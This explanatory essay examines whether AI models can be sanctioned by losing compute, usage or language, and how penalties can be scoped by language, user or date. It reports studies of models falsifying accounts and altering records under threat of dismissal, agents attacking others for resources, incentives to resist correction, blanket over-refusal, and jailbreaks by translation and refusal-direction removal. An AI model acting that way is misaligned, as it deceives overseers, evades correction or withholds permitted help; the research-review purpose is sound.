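In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training for persuasion made some models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that raised persuasiveness also tended to lower factual accuracy. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims. Rewarding a model for changing someone's mind encourages it to add claims whether or not they are true.

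Training that seems to concern only tone can still make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and had the chatbot's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the results. Error rates on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

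To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the drop in accuracy, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Those models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more so. The warm models did about as well as before on math tests and refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who ran only those tests before releasing a friendlier chatbot would not have noticed that it had become more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

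## Penalising the model itself by taking away compute, usage or language

The training penalties described so far are all low scores. David Stephen (2024), who writes about theories of the human mind, proposed instead taking away something the model uses. If a model produced misinformation or a deepfake, its operator would briefly cut its memory or compute. *AI Safety and Alignment*, Stephen's article for the technology site HackerNoon, argues that people and animals take care because they can lose something by making mistakes, while AI has "nothing to lose".

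A related article, *LLMs*, calls this "penalty-tuning" and adds usage and language to the things a model could lose. After pretraining, developers would teach the model that these losses can happen. If a user repeatedly tried to misuse it, the model would slow its replies or shut the user out to avoid being penalised itself. It would also record the prompts so that it could slow down again if they soon appeared elsewhere. Stephen thinks punishing users may not be enough when AI gives them abilities they would otherwise lack. The articles propose this as a research direction but give no detailed design or experiment.

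### What a model could lose

Reasoning is the easiest kind of compute to cut. *BudgetThinker* (2025), a method for controlling how long a model reasons, uses software to stop the reasoning at a set limit and insert a marker that prompts the model to give its final answer. Its tests use limits from 500 to 10,000 tokens, so a sanction could lower a model's limit from 10,000 towards 500. An operator could also cut memory by deleting the model's stored notes or reducing how much of a conversation it can process.

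The operator would cut usage by sending the model fewer requests. It could restrict the model's language by setting the probability of chosen tokens to zero, so that the model could no longer use certain words or write in Spanish, for instance.

For the threat of such losses to reduce misinformation, four premises have to hold:

1. The model can represent the threatened loss.
2. It is disposed to avoid that loss.
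3. The loss reliably follows harmful output.
4. The model avoids the loss by not producing harm, and not in some other way.

### Can the model represent the loss?

Any current chatbot can explain what a smaller token limit is, but it is harder for it to estimate how that limit would affect its work. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models attempt tasks such as fixing software and solving box-pushing puzzles. They then replayed each attempt and asked the model at every step how much more of its budget it would need to finish. In all 20 pairings of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. On attempts that eventually failed, the models still mostly predicted success after using 60 per cent of the budget.

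A model that underestimates how much compute it needs will probably also underestimate the harm a cut would do. But after fine-tuning, a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting whether it would finish rose from 25.5 to about 90 per cent, although the model remained poor at estimating how much compute it needed.

### Is it disposed to avoid the loss?

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling and colleagues (2024) had nine models play a game for points. With no other incentive, every model chose the highest-scoring option in all 50 runs. When the prompt said this option would also cause the model pain, every model gave up points at least some of the time. But only four showed a clear trade-off, in which most responses switched once the stated pain or pleasure passed a certain intensity.

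*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) warns that models in such games may simply rely on the everyday meaning of "pain". This matters for Stephen's proposal because human writing often describes people avoiding pain but rarely describes anyone avoiding a smaller token limit.

Stephen accepts that AI feels nothing, but the proposal only requires a tendency to choose outputs that preserve the model's compute. Developers would probably have to train that tendency into the model.

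### Does the loss reliably follow harm?

The operator needs a judge to decide when to impose the penalty. When misleading replies are rare, most of the judge's warnings can be wrong, and an operator that cut compute after each warning would then mostly punish harmless replies. Some harm also appears too late to punish, as with the mushroom cloud video that people only later linked to Ukraine.

The threat of a penalty is also weaker when offences go unreported. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran a simulated town of ten AI agents that could steal from, intimidate and punch one another. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. When agents could report crimes from anywhere, they reported about one in three. Even if every report led to a sanction, the average penalty per crime was only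 about 69 points, less than an agent gained from intimidation.

### Does the model avoid the loss by avoiding harm?

A model can protect its resources without making its output more truthful. If it loses compute for writing a false report about a dam but loses nothing for refusing, its safest policy is to refuse every request for a news report and stop responding to any novelist who repeats a request.

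Penalising the model can also hide the problem. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated company's accounts and told them they would be dismissed if losses continued. All four models reported accurately in profitable years, but each sometimes reported a false profit in loss-making years. Some also altered the underlying records.

The experiment had only five runs per model, and comparing good years with bad ones doesn't fully separate the effect of the threat from that of the losses. The threat also punished poor results, so a model could avoid it by making a false report. Stephen's penalty would punish the false report itself, which is a better incentive, but it applies only to falsehoods the judge detects, and models trained against an imperfect lie detector can learn to evade it.

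A loss that affected the model more strongly might not help either. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) strengthened the internal activity associated with pain in three Qwen models, then had them choose between buttons, including one that supposedly brought relief. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), a survey of such experiments, this raised the share of harmful choices from 0–4 per cent to 25–75 per cent. Describing a painful situation in the prompt instead never led to a harmful choice. The researchers had first fine-tuned the models to stop denying that they feel pain, so the public versions might behave differently.

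### A sanction has to be stored somewhere

The main objection to Stephen's proposal is that a running model retains no information about a past penalty in later conversations. Suppose a company halves a chatbot's reasoning limit for an hour because the chatbot wrote the false dam report. When the next user opens a conversation, the model has the same weights as before and nothing in its input mentions the penalty. Shorter reasoning may change its answers, but the model hasn't learned anything from the penalty. The limit may also affect thousands of other users who had nothing to do with the report.

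The penalty can affect later behaviour only if it changes the model's weights, appears in its context (the text the model receives with a request), or is saved in a memory that software later adds to the context.

Taking away a model's compute, usage or language becomes an ordinary training penalty if it changes the model's weights. Suppose developers train a model on pairs of tasks worth 1 point each. When a judge flags the first answer as misleading, the model gets half the usual reasoning tokens for the second task, and its chance of solving that task falls from 80 to 60 per cent. This lowers its average score by 0.2 points. The developers could create the same incentive by subtracting 0.2 from the score of the first answer, without training the model on hurried reasoning. If the judge misses a misleading answer, neither method penalises it.

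### Threats in a prompt

A sanction that appears only in the context is a threat in a prompt. Researchers have tested threats of lost points and fines, and models often respond weakly or in the wrong direction.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models a scoring rule like the one Kalai and colleagues propose, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time and got more than 10 per cent of answers wrong. At the highest penalty, a model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones would score −910, while one that always said "I don't know" would score 0.

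Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much the same when they varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. The models had some of the information they needed, since all ten scored better on a very hard exam at high penalties when the researchers used each model's stated confidence to decide whether to count its answer. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, though far too little.

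The same kind of penalty works much better in training than in a prompt. When Mohamadi and colleagues used it in the reward for a small Qwen model solving logic puzzles, penalties of 1 to 5 points cut wrong answers from about 15 per cent to below 2 per cent. A penalty of 20 made the model abstain on everything. For a larger Qwen model solving mathematics problems, a penalty of 10 cut errors from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent, but the model abstained on about a third of the problems. The prompt tests used different models and questions, so the comparison is inexact, but the difference is very large.

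Mentioning a fine can make a model less likely to follow a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models bought printer toner for a simulated company. A regulation required a certified supplier, and the cheapest one cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified supplier. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34 per cent. It returned to 100 per cent when the fine was larger and more likely.

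Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Late collections became more common because parents treated the fine as a price. However, five of the 12 models still complied fully under the small fine, and the fines applied to the company, not the model. Still, Stephen's penalty would be more like the small fine than the large one, because it would be brief and, with an imperfect judge, uncertain.

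News of someone else's punishment worked better for some models. With a more neutral statement of the rule and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 per cent of the time. This rose to 92 per cent when the prompt also included news that another company had been fined.

Other evidence on the tone of prompts is mixed. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness sometimes improved a model's answers and sometimes worsened them. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that threats can improve performance, but it covers only three models and does not establish that the threats caused the improvement.

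### Agents with memories and budgets

A defender of Stephen's proposal can reply that the objection fits chatbots better than agents, which may work on a task for hours, keep notes and have a limited budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt that gives an agent a fixed number of tokens and states that it will be told after each step how many remain. An operator could deduct tokens from that balance as a sanction, and the agent would have the reduced balance in its context for the rest of the task.

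This provides a place to store the sanction, but the agent also has to respond to it. In the simulated town, agents could read their sanctions, yet the sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of 57 sanctions, typically within one hour of game time. One agent, instructed to create conflict, received 54 of the 57. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that "a sanction that does not change the prompt may not change the behaviour". An agent working for a propagandist would be in much the same position, because it would still be under instructions to deceive.

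The other nine agents may have been easier to deter. They committed 28 crimes when told that a report might be proven, and 11 when told that it always would be and that the system could nearly always prove it. This is weak evidence, because all the agents ran on Grok models and each version was run only five times.

Results from economic games are similar. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally, so a player can profit by letting others pay. People usually contribute more if they can punish those who give little. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such increase with AI players of any size tested. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option to punish lowered contributions in the final round for four of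 nine models.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) has more favourable results. Nearly all of its most cooperative models joined a group that allowed punishments and rewards, and the best contributed about as much as people do. But these models kept cooperation going mainly through rewards, whereas people relied more on punishment.

### Who bears the loss

By the time a sanction takes effect, the person who asked for the false dam report may have left. The next user might be a resident asking whether the dam is safe, and the model would answer with less reasoning. If shorter reasoning makes the model wrong more often, the judge will flag more of its answers and trigger more cuts. Limiting the number of requests the model serves would make users wait longer, and blocking a language would shut out everyone who speaks only that language.

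Training a model to protect its compute could also make it harder to correct. Developers who find a fault may need to restrict the model, retrain it or switch it off, and a model trained to avoid such losses has an incentive to hide the fault or resist the correction. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a simulated world where they needed energy to survive. Under extreme scarcity, the larger models attacked other agents in more than 80 per cent of cases. A game that offers attack as an option differs greatly from using a chatbot, but the result is a reason for caution about making a model compete for its own resources.

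### Limits on the user

Companies already apply one part of Stephen's proposal by restricting users' access, which doesn't require the model to have anything to lose. Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. If a model writes the false dam report 2.7 per cent of the time, a user limited to five attempts has only about a 13 per cent chance of getting it. Companies can also ban accounts, as OpenAI did with the Russian and Iranian influence operations. A banned person, unlike a chatbot, remembers the loss, but can open another account or switch to an open-weight model.

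Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes the closest match to Stephen's idea of a model that shuts out people who misuse it. Claude can end a chat as a last resort, after several failed attempts to redirect a persistently harmful or abusive user, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells Claude not to do this when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

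Anthropic developed the feature mainly as part of its research on whether AI systems have welfare that deserves protection. It lets Claude leave a potentially distressing conversation, but Claude faces no penalty for staying. It is also much milder than what Stephen has in mind. The user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so the feature would barely slow a determined propagandist. Stephen's version would have to share records of suspicious prompts between conversations, and perhaps between companies. A mistaken record could then count against an honest novelist on several chatbots.

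## Can a penalty be limited to certain languages?

Developers who train a model in English to refuse requests for false disaster reports would normally want it to refuse a request for the burst-dam report in Portuguese too. But if Brazil were the only country that banned false reports of dam failures, a developer might want a penalty that applied only in Portuguese.

Refusals carry over well between widely spoken languages, but much less well to languages with few speakers. Developers could probably confine a penalty to one language, but anyone with a translation tool could avoid it.

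### Why refusals carry over

A model handles all its languages with one set of weights. Each layer turns a request into lists of numbers called activations, and requests with the same meaning tend to produce partly similar activations in different languages. If training in English links refusal to the parts these activations share, it affects other languages too.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested how much of this machinery is shared. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a "refusal direction", r. To remove it, they changed every activation x while the model was running:

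new x = x − (x · r) r

where x · r measures how far the activation points in that direction. Without this component, the model mostly stops refusing.

The researchers translated the requests into 13 languages. Removing a direction found in English made the models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions found in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance close to or above 90 per cent. Adding a direction had the opposite effect. With the English direction added, Google's Gemma answered no harmful requests in most languages but still answered 28 per cent of those in Yoruba.

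Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond its abilities. Most sets had clearly different directions, but adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect: the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused.

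Joad and colleagues didn't compare languages, but their result is a problem for anyone who wants to block one kind of falsehood in one language. Adding a refusal direction whenever a request is in Portuguese would also block many harmless requests.

### Weaker refusals in small languages

Researchers have known since 2023 that models refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to learn from. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) summarises two early studies. Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating requests into such languages, and Deng and colleagues found that models were more likely to give harmful replies in them.

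The gap remains large in small open-weight models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three of them in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Polish, 78.9 per cent in a middle group that included Hindi and Korean, and 43.9 per cent in six low-resource languages, including Swahili and Khmer. *LSR* (2026) reports a similar fall in refusals, from about 90 per cent in English to between 35 and 55 per cent in four West African languages.

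The number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests in it. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 4.9 per cent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 per cent in Belarusian, 61.5 per cent in Yoruba and 92 per cent in Tajik. Belarusian has fewer native speakers than Tajik or Yoruba, but it has more digital resources and is closely related to Russian, which may have helped the model refuse. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1 per cent in Belarusian but only to 43 per cent in Tajik.

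A joint test by government AI safety bodies found a much smaller gap. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that two open-weight models stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of their English results in nine other languages, including Swahili and Telugu. But the test measured the share of acceptable replies to a set of prompts that included harmless ones, which would tend to narrow the gap.

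Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless requests poorly in many languages other than English. Aziz and colleagues found that models can usually distinguish them, but that the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

Suppose a model refuses any request with a harmfulness score above 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In Swahili, harmful requests score about 4 and harmless ones about 0. The model still distinguishes the two kinds of Swahili request, but it answers both. Lowering the Swahili threshold to 2 would make it refuse only the harmful ones.

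Aziz and colleagues tried something similar with a small classifier, setting its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. They added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier labeled a request harmful, and removed the direction when it labeled the request harmless. In those languages, the models' refusal rate had been about 34 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and this method widened the gap to 54.5 points.

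### AI-TRAITS: disinformation in four languages

Most of those tests cover crime and other dangerous requests. The largest test of disinformation across languages is AI-TRAITS, a dataset of 1.6 million texts that Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards*. They took 324 false narratives, such as a claim that COVID-19 vaccines kill people, and asked eight models to write them up as news in English, Russian, Portuguese or Hindi.

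Some prompts specified only the output language. Others asked the model to tailor the text to one of 150 personas, imaginary readers defined by country, generation and political orientation (for example, a right-wing American baby boomer). The table gives the share of well-formed replies that contained the false article with no warning.

| Model | No persona | Tailored to a persona |
|---|---|---|
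| Grok-2 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.5% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% |

The remaining replies were refusals or articles with a disclaimer. Since a propagandist can delete a disclaimer, the share of usable articles was higher than the table shows. Asking for a tailored text raised compliance in every model except Llama, by up to 10 percentage points. None of these models is newer than 2024, so the comparison between languages is more useful here than the rates, which are weak evidence about current models.

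| Output language | No persona | Tailored to a persona |
|---|---|---|
| English | 75.6% | 83.5% |
| Russian | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Hindi | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| Portuguese | 80.7% | 84.0% |

Leite and colleagues report that Russian personas drew the most refusals from every model except Mistral. Grok refused only about 0.1 per cent of requests for tailored articles, and all of those refusals were for Russian ones. The researchers see this as a sign of safeguards specific to Russian.

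The Russian language alone doesn't seem to explain the extra refusals. The models complied slightly more often in Russian than in English when the prompt specified only the output language. Adding a persona raised compliance by nearly 8 points in English but only about 4 in Russian, which left compliance 3 points lower in Russian. All the Russian personas lived in Russia or Ukraine, so the models may have been reacting to those countries, perhaps because of the war. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to request English articles aimed at readers in Russia and Russian articles aimed at readers elsewhere.

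Leite and colleagues also conclude that safeguards are weaker in Portuguese and Hindi, because those languages had the fewest refusals. This is doubtful for Hindi, since models complied with tailored requests as often in Hindi as in Russian. The comparison also appears to show each language's share of a model's refusals, which would be higher for Russian and English because each covered two countries and so had twice as many tailored texts.

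Differences of a few points could also come from the judge, a Gemma model that was less accurate in Portuguese than in English. The researchers wrote all the prompts in English and changed only the language of the article, so the study doesn't show how models respond to someone who asks in Hindi.

### The same false claim in different languages

Answers to sincere questions also vary with language. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) found failure rates above 50 per cent in Russian and Chinese across ten chatbots. French had the lowest rate of the seven languages, at 34 per cent, according to NewsGuard's *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025). These failure rates include non-responses.

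*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test from July 2026 in which eleven chatbots answered neutral and leading questions about ten pro-China false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of answers in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 result because they count only false answers.

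ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot went against the overall pattern and did worse in English than in Mandarin. Each chatbot gave only 20 answers per language, so Meta AI's rise from 10 per cent false answers in English to 25 per cent in Mandarin is a change from two answers to five. The subject made a bigger difference than the language. In English, the chatbots repeated 33 per cent of claims about Taiwan and 15 per cent of claims about the West.

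Lin and Blachez attribute the language gap to the sources the chatbots use. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but when asked in Mandarin, it answered yes and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Penalizing false answers in English during training would do little about this, because the model relies on different pages in Mandarin.

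Models can also behave differently across languages for reasons unrelated to search. An Anthropic analysis, reported by The Decoder, found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and more inclined to question assumptions and correct details in English and Russian. The analysis describes Claude's manner rather than its accuracy. But training other models to be warmer made them agree more with users' false beliefs, so developers should check whether models also do this more in the languages where they are warmer.

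### Judges and fact checks in small languages

Developers could train directly in every language, but they would need a judge for each one. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models designed to flag unsafe requests in ten African languages. Nearly half scored 53 or less out of 100 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50 on an evenly split test.

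Judges can also mistake incompetence for safety. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with unsafe requests because their command of the language was too poor, not because they refused. If a developer counted these failures as refusals, the model would seem to become less safe as its language skills improved. Vij and colleagues note that replies in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejection, so a judge that looked for a blunt "no" could miss polite refusals.

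One workaround is to translate replies into English before judging them, as Wang and colleagues did. This may work for instructions for committing a crime, but whether a text misleads can depend on an implication or local reference that the translation loses. Training a judge on local examples seems more promising. Azime and colleagues built refusal detectors for African languages that performed 43.9 per cent better on average than existing ones.

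A judge of misinformation also needs the facts. Fact checking takes staff and money, so a language with few readers can support few fact checkers. A false story about a village dam may never be fact-checked in the local language, let alone in English. Wack and colleagues found that models reject a fabrication more often if fact checkers have debunked it. Speakers of small languages could therefore be worse off even if the model refused equally well in every language.

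### Confining a penalty to one language

In theory, a penalty on Portuguese requests alone would leave the replies to English requests unchanged, because each request has its own set of probabilities in the formula for training penalties. In practice, the model uses the same weights for both languages, so some of the effect would spread to English. To prevent this, developers would have to include English requests for the false dam report in training and reward the model for fulfilling them.

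A developer could also set a separate classifier threshold for each language, as Aziz and colleagues did to strengthen refusals. This could make a model refuse a type of request more readily in Portuguese alone. But anyone who downloaded an open-weight model could leave out the classifier, as they could any filter.

At least one commercial chatbot behaves very differently depending on the language. In a January 2026 study, the research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots about seven subjects of Russian propaganda. Euronews reports that Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer the questions in English. Ihor Samokhodskyi, who wrote the study, said in the Kyiv Independent that Alice described the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, as staged. The test can't show whether Alice's refusals came from training or from a filter.

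Even a penalty perfectly limited to Portuguese would be a poor match for the imaginary Brazilian law, because it would also apply to users in Portugal, Angola and Mozambique, and a user in Brazil could avoid it by writing in English. Limiting the penalty by the user's country would come closer to what the law required.

### What translation does to the limit

A propagandist who wants the dam report in Portuguese can ask for it in English and then have it translated. If the model writes the report 60 per cent of the time in English and 2.7 per cent in Portuguese, the Portuguese penalty makes almost no difference to someone willing to use a translation.

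A tool other than the model can do the translation, and translation tools are useful partly because they translate whatever text they are given. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate their harmful requests into 13 languages, and Ivanova used Google's paid translation service for Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik.

Translation also works against a penalty that is meant to apply everywhere but is weaker in some languages. Someone whose request fails in English can translate it into Swahili and translate the answer back. The result may be clumsy, because models write less well in languages like Swahili. A penalty confined to Portuguese lacks even that protection, because a propagandist can use the model's best language and lose little in translation.

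Developers could also train the model to refuse to translate false reports into Portuguese. That would hinder fact checkers and journalists, who often need to translate a false story to debunk it, and the propagandist could still use another tool.

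## Can a penalty be limited to certain uses, users or amounts of compute?

Developers can identify the language of a request from its text, but it is much harder to tell what the user will do with the reply, who the user is, or whether the person in a picture agreed to appear in it. Developers can make a penalty depend on these things, but they will misapply it whenever their evidence is wrong. Compute is easy to measure, but limits based on it are poorly suited to misinformation because small models can write false reports and generate fake faces.

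### Reward minus λ times harm

With a limited penalty, training maximises the average of

reward − λ(c) × harm

where c is the situation, harm is the judge's score for how harmful the reply is, and λ(c), read as "lambda of c", sets how heavily harm counts in that situation. As in ordinary training, developers also deduct something for moving away from the original model.

A developer might set λ to 0 for novelists and 10 for propagandists. If the false article about a burst dam has a harm score of 1, nothing else affects the reward, and β = 1, novelists still get the article 60 per cent of the time, while propagandists get it about once in 15,000 requests.

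That works only if the model can observe c. Suppose novelists send 80 per cent of these requests and propagandists 20 per cent, all in the same words. The model has one set of probabilities for each request, so training can only respond to the average penalty, 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. A penalty of 2 cuts the probability of the article to 17 per cent for everybody. Novelists then usually don't get the article, although the developer didn't mean to restrict them, and propagandists still get it about one time in six.

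A penalty can suppress harmless output outside its intended scope or miss harmful output within it. The penalty on the dam report does both, and raising λ for propagandists would catch more harmful output but also suppress more harmless output. To reduce both errors, the developer needs better evidence about c. Often the only evidence is what the user chooses to state, and propagandists will claim to be novelists if that claim lowers λ to 0.

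Other evidence is harder to fake but has its own weaknesses.

| What the limit depends on | Where the evidence comes from | How someone gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, such as fiction | The user's own statement | Lies about it |
| Type of account | The company's checks | Borrows a checked account |
| Consent to a likeness | A record from the person depicted | Uses a service without such records |
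| Country | The user's internet address | Uses a VPN |
| Date | A clock | Makes the picture earlier and saves it |
| Subscription | Billing records | Pays |

A company can check the date and the subscription almost perfectly, but neither is much help in predicting whether a picture will deceive anyone. The purpose matters far more, but a company can hardly check it.

### Teaching a model to tell situations apart

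In conditional training, developers label each training example with its situation, so that the model learns to behave differently under different labels. Translation researchers used such a label in 2016. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues trained a language model with "control codes", short pieces of text that set the style or content of what followed. A developer could pair the dam request with the finished article under a "fiction" label and with a refusal under a "news" label. The developer would also have to add the label to users' requests, because a propagandist could otherwise type "fiction".

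Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put the marker in the reply instead. During fine-tuning, each reply began with a special token, one for refusals and another for all other replies. When a request arrives, the trained model assigns a probability to the refusal token. If that probability is above a threshold, the software starts the reply with the token, and the model then usually refuses. Developers can change how often the model refuses by adjusting the threshold, without retraining.

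They can also use a separate token for each kind of refusal. A company might set the threshold for false news reports at 0.2 in a general chatbot and 0.9 in an app for novelists. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.5 in response to the dam request, the chatbot refuses and the app writes the report.

Jain and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five kinds of refusal: unsafe requests, incomplete questions, questions without a definite answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and requests that treat the model as a person. Switching off the token for one kind generally had little effect on the others. But refusals of requests that treat the model as a person were hard to control separately, because these requests often fitted other categories too.

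The model also made fewer mistakes when its training included harmless requests that closely resembled ones it should refuse. The researchers had only about 1,000 of these, compared with about 10,000 refusals. A developer trying to limit a misinformation penalty's effect on harmless requests would want many pairs of similar requests, such as one for a clearly labelled satirical front page and one for a forged front page.

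However, the five categories don't take into account who sent a request. Whether a question is incomplete doesn't depend on who asks it, but a novelist's request for a dam report falls in the same category as a propagandist's, even though their purposes differ. The thresholds in the example differ only because the company knows which app each request came from.

A badly chosen threshold can also produce misinformation. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, which is by H. G. Wells. The model corrects the mistake when the threshold is low, but replies that Orwell wrote the book in 1952 when it is high. Jain and colleagues treat the correction as a kind of refusal, so if a developer used one token for every kind of refusal, raising its threshold to help novelists could also stop the model from correcting false assumptions.

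Later work applies thresholds in other ways. Aziz and colleagues, for example, used a separate classifier and adjusted it for each low-resource language. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that directly changing a model's activations would be less precise. None of these controls restricts someone who has downloaded the weights, because they can set the thresholds themselves.

### Limits set by the operator

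An operator is a business that builds its own product on another company's model. It usually writes standing instructions for the model, and these can be evidence about c. For instance, a publisher could state that everyone using its app is working on a novel. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets operators adjust some of Claude's default behaviour within bounds that Anthropic sets.

This is better evidence than a user's own claim, because the publisher has a contract and an account it could lose. But the owner of a fake local news site can also become an operator and write the same sentence. The developer would have to check what the operator's product does, and recheck it regularly, because the operator can change it later.

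### Satire, campaign advertising and research

European labelling law treats satire more leniently. The European Commission's guidelines list three kinds of evidence for deciding whether a work is satire: its style, where people come across it, and what the audience expects. Only the style is available when an image is generated, because the image has not been published yet.

A penalty that exempted satire would therefore have to depend mainly on an image's style. It could allow a cartoon of the mayor asleep in front of the broken dam and penalise a realistic photograph of the same scene, much as ChatGPT switched to cartoons for election fraud. The penalty would also fall on realistic satire that audiences understand, such as a doctored photograph on a television comedy show.

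The guidelines give advertising no general exemption. An advertisement with an AI-made version of a celebrity is a deepfake, but one in which mice argue about cheese is not. If a work is both informative and creative, the ordinary labelling rule applies. A campaign film in which an opponent gives an invented speech would probably need an ordinary label, even if it is funny.

Requiring consent would partly solve the problem for either a training penalty or a filter. A campaign can easily prove that its own candidate agreed to appear, so a company could allow pictures of that candidate and block pictures of the opponent. This would stop some deceptive attacks, but it would also stop ordinary mockery of the opponent. It would not stop the campaign from showing its own candidate in front of an invented crowd. Checking that the account belongs to a real campaign would identify who is responsible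 for the picture, but would not show whether the picture is honest.

Research is easier to exempt. Few people need two thousand false articles to train a classifier, so a company could check each applicant by hand and lower λ for their accounts. The remaining risk is that somebody leaks the articles or lends out the account. Researchers who audit a company's safeguards should not have this exemption, because it would hide what ordinary users can get from the model.

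### Blocking candidates around an election

Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) carried out such an audit in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*. They turned news headlines about eight politicians into 400 prompts for photographs and sent them all to three image services every week for 18 weeks, from early August to the end of November 2024.

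Stability AI blocked almost nothing until about two weeks before the election. Within a single week, it went from blocking under 1 per cent of the 400 prompts to blocking about 64 per cent. It blocked 96 per cent of prompts about people on the two presidential tickets and 31.5 per cent of those about the other politicians. The extra blocking stopped about two weeks after the election. Greene and colleagues found no clear change of policy to explain this.

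Although the company knew the date, the limit blocked some harmless pictures and could not prevent all harmful ones. Some of the prompts described ordinary events such as a campaign rally, and anyone could have made a fake photograph of a candidate in September and posted it on the eve of the vote.

Stability AI's technology also remained available through StarryAI, another of the three services, which ran a modified version of Stability AI's open-weight generator, Stable Diffusion XL. StarryAI blocked none of the 7,200 requests.

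According to the error message users saw, Stability AI's moderation system had flagged the request, which suggests that the company used a filter rather than training. A filter suits a temporary limit because it can check the date. A model's weights don't change from week to week, so a trained penalty could apply only on certain dates if the company added the date to each request and trained the model to respond to it.

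OpenAI's DALL-E 3 applied nearly the same rule whatever the date. It blocked some prompts and rewrote the others to remove politicians' names. Every prompt in the study named a politician, but only 1 per cent still did after rewriting. For example, a request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for an unnamed male politician. The rule covered the whole period before the election, but it also affected nearly every harmless request for a picture of a politician.

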